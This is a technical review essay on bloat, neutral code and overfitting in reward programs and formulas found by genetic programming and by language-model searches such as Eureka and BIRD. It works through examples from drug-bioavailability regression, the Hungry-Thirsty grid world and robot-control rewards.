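def shaped(near, next_near, pressed):
    before = 5 if near else 0
    after = 5 if next_near and not pressed else 0
    return 3 * (plain(near, next_near, pressed) + 0.9 * after - before)
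```

The first program returns 0, 0 and 10 for approaching, hovering and pressing, and the second returns 13.5, −1.5 and 15. They still rank all policies identically. Comparing the code line by line or comparing the numbers won't reveal this, but researchers have built a measure, EPIC, that ignores scaling and shaping.

The guarantee applies to the best policy, which a learner with limited time may never find. Unlike the plain reward, the shaped reward gives an untrained arm something to learn from on its first approach. For some learning algorithms, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its estimate of how good each state is.

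A bad estimate can slow the learner down. With the potentials swapped, so that "far" has 5 and "near" has 0, approaching lowers the reward by 5 immediately, while staying put lowers it by 0.5 per step. Pressing is still the best plan, but an arm that has not yet discovered the press is likely to stay where it is.

Scaling rewards can matter too, because some learners choose between options with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their estimated value. If pressing at once is worth 9 and waiting a step is worth 8.1, such a learner favors pressing by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the odds to about 8,100 to 1, so the learner almost never tries waiting.

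Fitness is therefore not a reliable test of whether two reward programs are equivalent. A search may score `shaped` far above `plain` because its policies learn faster, even though both rewards have the same best policy. It may also give the button program the same score with and without the force penalty, even though the two versions are not equivalent.

### Reading a program that contains neutral code

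Judging a reward program by its length often makes it seem more complicated than it is. The function `shaped` has several more terms to check than `plain`, but the only goal it encodes is still a press. Length can also make a program seem simpler than it is. The single line that adds 0.5 for being near is shorter than the equivalent shaping term, but it can make hovering earn more reward than pressing. A reader can tell the two apart with algebra if the code keeps the potential recognisable. However, an evolved program may scatter the shaping term over several lines, or leave out the half that subtracts the bonus.

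The force penalty is harder to judge. In a training log like Eureka's, it would be zero at every step, just like a term that could never be triggered. A reader can't tell from the log or the code whether the arm will ever press hard enough to trigger the penalty, because that depends on where people will use the arm.

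## Drug bioavailability: are longer programs the ones that overfit?

In GP experiments on drug data since 2009, researchers have removed the bloat from programs and found that the overfitting remained. Padding makes a reward program harder to read, and many researchers expect it to make the program less reliable on new cases too, because a long program has more room for accidental details of the training data. The minimum description length principle formalizes this idea by defining the best model of a data set as the one that takes the least information to encode. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a paper on building data features with GP and a language model, still lists overfitting among the results of bloat.

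### Formulas for predicting bioavailability

Oral bioavailability is the percentage of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream after passing through the liver. Drug developers want to predict it from a molecule's structure. *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (Silva and Vanneschi, 2009) evolved formulas for this, using data on 260 molecules. Each molecule had one measured bioavailability and 241 descriptors, which are numbers describing its structure. Each run trained on a random 70% of the molecules (182) and tested on the other 78. With more descriptors than training molecules, some descriptors will match the training values by chance, so even a short formula can overfit.

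To control length, Silva and Vanneschi used operator equalisation, which limits how many programs of each length the population can hold. It sorts programs into bins by length. If the bins are five nodes wide, programs of 1 to 5 nodes go into the first bin, those of 6 to 10 into the second, and so on. In each generation, bin b gets this many places:

$$\text{capacity}_b = \mathrm{round}\left(N\,\frac{\bar f_b}{\sum_i \bar f_i}\right)$$

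Here N is the population size and f̄_b is the average fitness in the bin, where higher is better. Lengths with higher average fitness therefore get more places in the population. *Extending Operator Equalisation* (Silva and Dignum, 2009) introduced this self-adjusting version. In the original method, the user had to specify the distribution of lengths.

Crossover and mutation produce children as usual, and a child enters the population if the bin for its length has a free place. If the bin is full, the child must be fitter than every program already in it. If the bin doesn't exist yet, the child must be fitter than every earlier program in the run. Programs can still become long, but a padded copy of the best program only ties with the original, so it can't open a new bin.

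### Errors with and without bloat

Silva and Vanneschi tested two versions of operator equalisation. Both were free of bloat and produced smaller programs than standard GP, without performing worse on new molecules.

Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, returned to the same data and compared 16 methods, each with 500 programs and 50 generations. In plots of typical runs, the length axis extends to 400 nodes for standard GP and 150 for operator equalisation. The paper also reports errors only as plots. The final training errors fit on a scale from 20 to 35 percentage points, while the test errors are plotted from 20 to 80, which still leaves out many outliers. Test errors did not differ significantly between the methods, but they varied so widely that a modest benefit from shorter programs could have gone unnoticed.

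One of the 16 methods gave every bin the same number of places. It fitted the training molecules significantly better than all the others, and its programs ended up about as short as those from ordinary operator equalisation. It had the best test error partway through the run but then began to overfit, even though controlling length had prevented bloat.

Silva tried this flat version after noticing that ordinary operator equalisation was already nearly flat on these data, because almost every generation contained a few formulas with enormous errors. Suppose three bins have average errors of 30, 35 and 40, and the method converts errors to fitness by subtracting them from the worst one. The fitnesses are then 10, 5 and 0, and the first bin gets two thirds of the places. If a fourth bin has an average error of 10,000, the first three fitnesses become 9,970, 9,965 and 9,960, and those bins get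 almost equal shares. Silva concluded that the method probably avoided bloat because it never stopped searching among short programs.

The same experiments are some evidence against crossover bias as the main cause of bloat. Another method produced several pairs of children from each pair of parents and kept only the best, which eliminated most of the tiny, unfit programs. If those programs drove the growth, removing them should have slowed it markedly, but the effect was minimal.

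Dick, Rimoni and Whigham (2015), in *A Re-Examination of the Use of Genetic Programming on the Oral Bioavailability Problem*, later found that the data included descriptors with no information and contradictory relationships between descriptors and bioavailability. Over many random splits, GP did no better than other regression methods, and typically no better than predicting the training average for every molecule. If neither long nor short formulas can predict bioavailability, their equal test errors are weak evidence about whether longer formulas overfit more. The flat version is still a counterexample to the idea that preventing bloat prevents overfitting.

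Vanneschi and Silva (2009), in *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming*, had a similar result on a second problem, where operator equalisation removed bloat but not overfitting. They argued that the two are independent, but the evidence shows only that removing bloat isn't enough to prevent overfitting. Gonçalves (2016), in *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, describes a comparison by Castelli and colleagues on drug toxicity in which selecting for both low error and small size gave the best test errors. Some pressure towards shortness may therefore have helped, but the shortest programs, which operator equalisation produced, were not the best.

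### Length and functional complexity

Overfitting depends on the function a program computes, and a long program can compute a simpler function than a short one. The formula (x + 1)·(x + 1) − x·x − 1 has 13 nodes, and removing any of its three terms changes the result, but it simplifies to the straight line 2x. The formula cos(πx) has only four nodes, but it oscillates indefinitely.

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed separate measures of the three properties. Their measure of bloat divides the relative growth in average length since the first generation by the relative fall in average error:

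$$\text{bloat}(g) = \frac{(\bar\ell_g-\bar\ell_0)/\bar\ell_0}{(\bar E_0-\bar E_g)/\bar E_0}$$

If average length rises from 20 to 60 nodes while average error falls from 40 to 30, length has grown by 200% and error has fallen by 25%, so bloat is 200/25 = 8. If length then reaches 200 nodes and error falls only to 29, bloat is about 33.

Overfitting is zero whenever the best program has a lower error on the test data than on the training data, or has the lowest test error so far. Otherwise, it is the current gap between test and training error minus the gap when test error was lowest. If the lowest test error was 34, with a training error of 30, and the errors are now 40 and 25, overfitting is 15 − 4 = 11. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, point out that this measure depends on how researchers split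 the data.

The measure of functional complexity joins neighbouring points on a program's graph with straight lines and adds up the sizes of the changes in slope. At x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the 13-node formula has a slope of 2 throughout, so its complexity is 0. The cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so its slopes are −2, 2, −2 and 2. The slope changes by 4 three times, giving a complexity of 12. But with data only at x = 0, 2 and 4, the cosine would equal 1 at every point and its complexity would also be 0. The measure can therefore miss oscillations between data points, where an overfitted formula may be most wrong.

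This measure has not predicted overfitting well in practice. According to Gonçalves, the 2010 experiments found no clear relation between it and overfitting. *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) tested it alongside another measure, based on how irregular a function is. Both were generally poor indicators, although the second might identify extreme cases.

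Selecting for smoothness has worked better than selecting for compactness. Gonçalves describes an experiment by Vladislavleva and colleagues (2009) that compared two versions of GP on nine regression problems. Both favoured low error, but one also favoured compact formulas, while the other favoured functions that a low-degree polynomial could approximate. The second version had significantly lower test errors on every problem, although its formulas were bulky and hard to interpret.

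Geometric semantic GP, a newer variant, mutates a parent program T by keeping all of it and adding a small multiple of the difference between two random programs, giving T + m·(R₁ − R₂). Every child is therefore longer than its parent. But if both random programs return values between 0 and 1 and m is 0.1, a mutation changes no output by more than 0.1. Gonçalves found that the original form of this method overfits, as standard GP does, but that it generalises very competitively with a suitable mutation operator. Its programs still keep growing unless something simplifies them.

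Recent work supports distinguishing length from complexity. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), a thesis on evolving formulas from data, describes a simplification experiment that made formulas much less complex without changing their size. The simplified formulas had fewer non-linear functions and fewer deep chains of operations.

There is also a theoretical reason to limit length. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula f a search could return satisfies

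$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + C_1RG\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}} + C_2B\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal T|}{m}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here L is the expected error on new data, L̂ is the training error, m is the number of training examples and s is the maximum number of nodes. The first square-root term accounts for fitting the numerical constants, where R limits their size and G measures how strongly they affect the output. The second accounts for choosing among the |𝒯| tree structures that the size and depth limits allow, where B limits the size of the output. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. Since log|𝒯| grows roughly in proportion to s, allowing four times as many nodes about doubles both terms.

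The bound does not imply that a long program is worse than a short one from the same search, because s is the size limit rather than the program's own size. A five-node formula from a search that allowed 1,000 nodes gets the same guarantee as a 1,000-node formula with the same training error. Longer programs may also overfit far less than the bound allows. A low size limit gives little protection if constants can be arbitrarily large. With a precise enough choice of c, the four-node formula cos(cx) can pass close to any values between −1 and 1 at suitably spaced points, and so memorise a training set.

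### Changing the training cases between generations

Another way to reduce overfitting is random sampling, in which the search draws a new random subset of the training data each generation and selects programs by their fit to that subset alone. A program that exploits a peculiarity of one subset tends to be outcompeted on the next. Goncalves and Silva (2011), in *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, tried this on a toy problem designed so that a perfect fit to the training data guaranteed poor test results. Random sampling significantly reduced overfitting when its settings made the subsets vary as much as possible.

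Gonçalves later tested the technique on three sets of drug data, with 30 runs of 200 generations for each method and half of the molecules held back for testing. The tasks were predicting bioavailability (now with 359 molecules), how much of a drug binds to proteins in the blood (131) and the dose that kills half of the test animals (234). Standard GP clearly overfitted, and so did runs using subsets of 50% or more of the training data. Subsets of 5%, or about nine molecules in the bioavailability task, avoided overfitting and had significantly lower test errors than standard GP on all three tasks. Even selecting on a single molecule per generation did significantly better than standard GP on the protein and lethal-dose tasks.

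Training on so little data slows learning. In *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming with Interleaved Sampling*, Gonçalves and Silva therefore alternated between training on a single case and training on all of them. Gonçalves found that a fixed schedule that mostly used all the data overfitted like standard GP, while one that mostly used single cases behaved like random sampling. A random schedule worked best. When each generation had a 75% chance of using a single case, test errors were significantly lower than standard GP's on all three tasks, and at 50% they were lower on two.

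Interleaving might only have delayed overfitting, since the programs saw less data in the same number of generations. To check, Gonçalves extended the 50% runs to 400 generations and the 75% runs to 800, so that on average these runs used the full data as often as standard GP. The longer runs still beat standard GP in five of six comparisons. On bioavailability, though, beating standard GP may mean little more than getting closer to the training average.

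The programs that overfitted less in these experiments were also smaller, but this doesn't show that their shorter length caused the improvement, because the sampling could have caused both. Azad, Medernach and Ryan (2014), in *Efficient approaches to interleaved sampling of training data for symbolic regression*, proposed replacing the single-case generations with random search, or with generations that only minimise tree size. Either would interrupt the fitting of the full training set, and that interruption may be an important part of why interleaving works.

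### Short and long rewards

These formulas overfit by matching a table of correct answers too closely. Reward programs have no such table, but even a very short program can overfit to the scenarios used to select it.

Suppose the button in every training scenario is on a wall one metre to the right of the arm's base, at the height where the hand starts. The reward x − 1, where x is the hand's horizontal position in metres, has three nodes. It is negative until the hand reaches the wall, so a trained arm moves right and presses the button. A more general reward uses the button's position (a, b):

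$$-\sqrt{(x-a)(x-a)+(y-b)(y-b)}$$

The longer reward has 17 nodes and trains arms to press the button as well as x − 1 does, so the two rewards have the same fitness and any length penalty would favour x − 1. If someone moves the button 30 cm up the wall, x − 1 gives an arm trained on it no incentive to reach for the button, while the longer reward does. Adding a dozen redundant clips to the longer reward would bloat it, but it would still direct the arm to the button.

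Moving the button between generations would help a search reject x − 1. However, Gonçalves's populations of 500 programs had 200 generations to recover from an unlucky draw, and language-model searches are far smaller. A language-model search that tested each batch on a single button position could easily discard a good reward, or keep x − 1 because the button happened to be at the starting height. Testing every reward on several positions is safer but requires more training runs.

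## Hungry-Thirsty: rewards found by search and by people

The closest comparison between rewards found by search and rewards written by people comes from Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world. Researchers have used exhaustive search, GP and human experts to design rewards for it. Most of the rewards in these studies are four numbers, so they can't be bloated, but they can still be opaque, overfitted or exploitable.

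### The best of 3,240 rewards

The agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and neither moves during the agent's life. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, which is effectively the number of meals it eats. Drinking doesn't increase fitness directly, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes thirsty and can't eat.

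The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so there are four cases, each with one reward value. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. For each combination, they trained agents for 75,000 steps in randomly drawn layouts, using several settings of the learner, and scored the reward by the average fitness at the best setting.

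The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A direct copy of fitness, with 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly, probably because it was never negative and so didn't push the agents to explore. The agents began with value estimates close to 0, so under a negative reward any action they tried soon looked worse than the ones they hadn't.

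Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because some of the other rewards that copied fitness also gave hunger a negative value. Every reward that beat the best of these also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 (the difference between −0.01 and −0.05), and only penalties close to it helped. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but made this so rewarding that the agent ate too rarely.

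The other two numbers are harder to read. The best reward gives twice as much for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty as for one that doesn't, as if thirst were desirable. But the agent has no control over this. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst then returns with probability 0.1 whatever it does. On average a meal therefore earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.55$$

Changing the pair to −0.35 for thirsty and 0.65 for not thirsty gives the same average. The old pair appears to encourage thirst after a meal and the new one to discourage it. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so a reader who doesn't know how the environment works can misread even a reward of four numbers.

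### Genetic programming on the same grid

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. If the reward also depended on which of the 36 squares the agent was in, it would need 144 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ rewards to try. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead evolved reward programs with a system called PushGP. These programs are sequences of instructions that take their inputs from stacks and put their results back on them. An instruction does nothing if the stacks hold too few inputs for it, so neutral code arises easily.

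The best evolved reward that used only hunger and thirst as inputs beat the best of the 3,240 rewards, because GP could choose values between those on the preset list. Adding the agent's two coordinates as inputs slowed the search for about ten generations, but the search ended with a slightly better reward.

Niekum then added two or four irrelevant variables, each a random integer from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, and Niekum concluded that the search had quickly learned to ignore them. The fitness curves support this conclusion about behaviour, but the irrelevant variables may still have appeared in neutral code. The paper includes no evolved programs or program lengths, so its results don't show whether the rewards were compact.

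In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) wrote that searching for a reward might be especially useful when environments vary, when they change over time and when agents live only briefly. Langdon's notes on the article, in a bibliography of GP research, describe the gain in an unchanging world as statistically significant but apparently slight. It was larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. This makes sense, because a long-lived agent in a stable world has time to discover the value of water by itself. According to the same notes, the programs used only floating-point numbers, which made the system much like ordinary tree-based GP. The pressures that lengthened the ant programs could therefore have acted on these rewards too.

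A high score also doesn't show that an evolved reward contains much insight. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Gulčíková, 2025) used GP to evolve extra reward terms for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In some cases, agents learned up to 15 times faster with the evolved terms than with the sparse reward alone, and the terms still worked when the physics of the task changed. But randomly generated terms also helped somewhat, and the evolved terms beat them mainly with one of the two learning algorithms tested.

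### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues watched 30 experts, most of them PhD students, design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 worked on a four-by-four one. An episode lasted 200 steps.

The available algorithms could all learn from a plain copy of fitness, but 97% of the participants added hints anyway. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers then compared the fitness of the best policy for each submitted reward with that of the best possible policy. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed this test. Only 47% also passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to describe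 the task.

The table compares some of the participants' rewards with fitness and with the best reward from the exhaustive search.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of the 3,240 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 20, tried earlier | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
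| Participant 20, submitted | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

Under Participant 23's reward, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 at every step without ever eating, even though the reward looks sensible in giving the worst state the lowest value and the best state the highest. If the agent walks to the food instead and arrives without becoming thirsty, it can expect ten meals before thirst returns. Each meal is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, which is 0.45 more per step than drinking, or 4.5 in total. On the way back it is hungry and thirsty, and earns 0.55 less per step than it would at the water.

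On the four-by-four grid, the walk back takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and lowers the total reward by 1.65, so the trip is worthwhile. In the hardest layout it takes 9 steps and loses 4.95, which is more than the meals gained. (This ignores discounting and the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food.) The best policy is then to stay at the water, much as the arm in the button task hovers. Participant 25's reward has the same fault more severely. Ten meals add 5.65 more than drinking, but the 9-step return loses 11.7.

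During the session, Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. About 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time, while 83% chose values by ranking how good the states were.

The experts also had limited feedback. Each new agent trained in one randomly chosen layout, and food and water are in opposite corners in only 4 of the 12 possible layouts. An expert who tested a reward once therefore had a two in three chance of not seeing it in any of those 4.

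### Overfitting to the learner

Of the 30 participants, 22 tried more than one reward and submitted one that passed in the neighbouring-corner layouts. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of these 22 (68%) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. They retested each participant's rewards with three standard neural-network learning algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submission as overfitted if, with any one of the three, the agent spent at least 20,000 more of its million training steps not hungry under a reward the participant had discarded than under the submitted one.

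With DDQN, the reward Participant 20 submitted led to 1,031 steps without hunger, while one the participant had tried earlier led to 138,092. Both rewards make fetching food better than staying at the water, so the submitted one failed because the agent did not learn the behavior that reward favors. Its values are mostly 50 to 150 times larger in magnitude than the earlier reward's, and large rewards can make neural networks hard to train.

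The 68% figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it sounds. A reward is formally overfitted only if it does better than the alternative in the setting it was chosen for, and the retest didn't check this because it left out each participant's own algorithm and settings. Some participants may instead have discarded a better reward by mistake. A discarded reward also had several chances to win, because there were several rewards and three algorithms to compare.

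The paper's computational experiments give firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards, using the same basic learning method as the exhaustive search, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates.

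One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. In a repeat with 1,000 agents per setting, average fitness was about 5,000 to 20,000 steps out of 400,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

Even the thirst penalty may depend on the set-up. In these shorter episodes, the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for not being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. Among 107 rewards the experts wrote, one that simply copied fitness worked best for both PPO and A2C, although it had done very poorly in the 2009 search. The best reward thus depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as the task. This supports searching for a reward to suit a particular learner, but not reusing that reward with another learner without testing it again.

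People can therefore produce overfitted and exploitable rewards after only about four attempts, so these faults are not unique to automated search. The comparison is loose because most participants were students who had an hour, and professional designers may do better with more time.

### A reward with 22 operations

Longer evolved rewards are harder to check, partly because few papers print them. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) prints one. Its system, LISR, evolves reward programs as trees, using crossover and mutation. It limits each tree to three layers of operations to keep the rewards much simpler than a neural network. Half of the agents in the population learn from these rewards, and the policies of the other half evolve directly. After each generation, the system ranks all the policies by their score in the environment.

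LISR did better than evolving policies alone on three of four simulated robots. Agents with only the evolved rewards learned little on the robots but reached the maximum score in two simple games. The printed reward comes from one of these games, PixelCopter, in which a helicopter must avoid the floor, the ceiling and a series of blocks. The reward uses 22 operations, whereas the neural-network method that the paper compares it with has 5,634 parameters.

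Sheikh and colleagues write that they cannot claim the reward is interpretable. They do say that it is relatively easy to analyse and appears to rely on trigonometric functions of positions. Rewritten with descriptive names and some terms left out, it looks like this:

```
u = -abs(action - min(tan(cos(block_x)), cos(ceiling)))
if position < 0:
    v = max(1, floor, action, ...) / 10   # other terms omitted
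else:
    v = action ** 2
match = 1 if u == v else 0
return min(action / 10, match)
```

The trigonometric functions appear only in `u`, which is minus an absolute value and so can never be above 0. The value of `v` can never be below 0, because it is either a square or at least a tenth. The two are equal only if both are 0, which requires the action to be 0 as well. In that case `match` is 1, but `action / 10` is 0, so the program returns 0. In every other case `match` is 0. The whole program therefore simplifies to

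$$\min(\text{action}/10,\; 0)$$

None of the positions affects the reward. Two operations give the same reward as all 22 in every possible state, and the rest are neutral code, like the dead branches in Langdon's multiplexer programs. The depth limit kept the program small enough to check by hand, which would be hopeless for a network with thousands of parameters, but it did not keep out neutral code. A reader who trusted the variable names would also misunderstand what the reward depends on.

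The reward that remains is a poor guide to flying. PixelCopter has two actions, accelerating upwards or doing nothing, and the paper does not give the numbers that represent them. If neither number is negative, the reward is 0 at every step and the agent learns nothing from it. If one is negative, the agent gets the most reward by always choosing the other action, which sends the helicopter into the ceiling or the floor. The system picks its best policy by the actual game score, so it could pick one that learned little from its reward.

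## Eureka and BIRD: reward code revised by language models

The PixelCopter reward was hard to read partly because random mutation and crossover had assembled it. Language models write reward code more like an engineer, with named terms and comments. In Eureka (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks, and these rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks.

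### One run of Eureka

A Eureka run has five rounds. In the first, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, and Eureka keeps only the one whose policy does the task best. The next prompt contains that program and its training log, which lists the value of every reward term and the task score at ten points during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions independently of one another. Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 reward programs for each task.

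The prompt also gives advice on reading the log. If the policy almost never succeeds, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale any term that is much larger than the rest, and rescale, rewrite or discard any term that hardly changes during training.

The advice on unchanging terms helps remove some neutral code. In a search for a reward that makes a humanoid run, GPT-4 deleted a term called `track_reward` that had been zero throughout training. The same advice could lead GPT-4 to delete the button program's force penalty.

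### A revised reward for a robot hand

In another task, a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. One revision looks like this, slightly simplified and with a comment added. Plus signs mark new lines, and the minus sign marks a deleted one.

```
  rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
  rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
  rotation_temp = 20.0                  # never used
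+ spin = norm(object_angvel)
+ if spin > 5.0:
+     penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5.0))
+ else:
+     penalty = 0
- total = rotation_reward
+ total = rotation_reward - penalty
```

The task score, a count of consecutive successes, rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each figure is the highest value in one training log, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

GPT-4 had been prompted to use a named constant in every transformed term. It defined `rotation_temp` but hardcoded 20 in the formula, so an engineer could not tune the reward by changing `rotation_temp`. The constant is not a reward term, so it never appears in the log, and it remained after the revision.

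A policy can escape the new penalty by spinning the object faster, as it can with the spin penalty in Eureka's other printed example. The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, more than the average rotation reward of 0.32, but about 0.00005 at a speed of 6.

The revision also did not fix an older fault. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, called a quaternion, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. If the object matches the target exactly but its quaternion has the opposite signs, the dot product is −1 and the rotation reward is exp(−20), or practically zero, even though the task counts this as a success.

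After the first reading, the logged rotation reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 while successes rose steadily. The prompt's advice was to rescale, rewrite or discard such a term, but GPT-4 described it as "mostly adequate" and added the penalty.

### Keeping more candidates alive

Eureka's greedy choice can lose a good idea because of one badly chosen weight. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) spreads its rewards over 13 separate populations, called islands. GPT-4 either changes one term of a parent or combines the best terms of two parents from the same island. The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average, and rewards occasionally migrate between islands. Gains shrank with each generation and levelled off by the fifth of seven.

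*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch is a chain of revisions. The search favours branches that have scored well or rarely been tried, so it can return to an early reward that Eureka would have discarded. RF-Agent sometimes prompts the model to add or remove a term, and sometimes to adjust only the weights.

### Six methods with matched budgets

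Papers on reward search usually test their own method with their own choice of tasks and language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts six published methods into one framework, called BIRD. Three of them are Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent. Of the others, R\* also tunes the numbers in each reward separately, CARD revises a single reward at a time, and RDA ranks rewards by a model's judgement of video frames instead of by the task score.

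Claude Opus 5 writes all the rewards. The 21 tasks are ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator (such as hopping and swimming), four assistive tasks from Assistax (such as feeding a person), and walking and crawling from HumanoidBench. Each search trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards, except for CARD, which trains only four. Within each benchmark, every method uses the same learning algorithm.

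REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods consistently beat another. The team also tested 30 design choices across several methods, and only four clearly helped. Feedback on each reward term was not among them, although Ma and colleagues found that removing it from Eureka cut the average score on their tasks by 28.6%. The two tests used different tasks and language models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

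Later rounds of revision helped less than earlier ones. In a separate test on the Meta-World tasks, the BIRD team gave Eureka a budget of 80 rewards and divided it into rounds in different ways. A single round of 80, with no feedback, did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. Most of these tasks are easy enough that almost any split solves them. With only 16 rewards, a single round did worst on three of the ten tasks, so revision can still help when a task is hard and the budget is small.

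*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from revision. On each of four tasks, the best program from 30 successive revisions far outperformed the best of 30 independent drafts. On one grid-world task, the drafts succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, while the best revised program reached 97%. However, LIMEN, the system tested, also rewrites the code that determines what the agent observes. Revising the reward alone reached only 19% on that task, so most of the gain there came from better observations.

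### Weighted sums and growth

The BIRD team suggests a likely reason for the diminishing returns. Most of the rewards are weighted sums,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(s,a),$$

where each rₖ is a term such as closeness to the button and wₖ is its weight. Later rounds, on this account, mainly tune the weights and seldom change the structure.

If that is right, little bloat can occur. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.05 doesn't change the number of terms, so δ, the language model's own contribution to growth in the size equation, is zero. Selection also adds little growth, because it can lengthen programs only if they differ in length.

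The weighted sum results partly from how researchers set up the search. In their prompt, Hazra and colleagues ask for a sum of terms, and Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, start their search from a weighted template for robot navigation. By contrast, *R^2E* (2026) allows rewards with extensive branching and a memory of earlier steps, which could grow in ways that a list of weights cannot.

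No study found so far reports how the length of reward code, or its number of terms, changes from round to round. LIMEN counts the nodes in each reward's syntax tree and uses the count to keep programs of different sizes in its archive. Publishing those counts by round would show how reward size changes in at least one system. Jaswal and colleagues report that the model tends to write needlessly large observations when nothing constrains it, such as one with 174 features for a task that only required picking up an object. It may do the same with rewards.

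The direct evidence so far consists of a few revisions that researchers chose to describe, including Eureka's. Gao and colleagues trace successive rewards for swinging a cup. The CARD paper, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), describes two revisions of a reward for unlocking a door. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares the first and last rewards for a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door.

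| Revision | Terms added | Terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, round 1 to 2 | Spin penalty | None |
| Humanoid, round 1 to 2 | Upright posture | Tracking term that was always zero |
| Humanoid, round 2 to 3 | Energy use | None |
| Door unlocking, first revision | Rotation | None reported |
| Door unlocking, second revision | Success, with an extra bonus inside the grip term | None reported |
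| Cup swinging, three revisions | Handle distance, then steadiness in rotation, then steadiness in movement | None reported |
| Key and door, three revisions | Penalty for standing still | Bonus for holding the key, penalty late in the episode |

The number of reward terms rises in five of the table's seven rows, stays the same in one and falls in one. This is some evidence against the idea that revision mainly tunes weights. But papers tend to print revisions that make an interesting change, so the table probably overstates how often terms are added. The BIRD paper does not report how often its rewards changed in structure.

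Several of these additions came with higher scores, so they may not be bloat. One way to check would be to delete the new term, retrain the policy several times and see whether the gain disappeared. The growth is also small. One new term in every revision would add only four terms over a five-round search, whereas Langdon's multiplexer programs grew to hundreds of thousands of nodes.

R\* is the most likely of the six methods to show something like classical bloat. It produces a quarter of each batch by inserting a term from one stored reward into another, without using the language model. The reward gets longer each time unless the inserted term replaces an old one.

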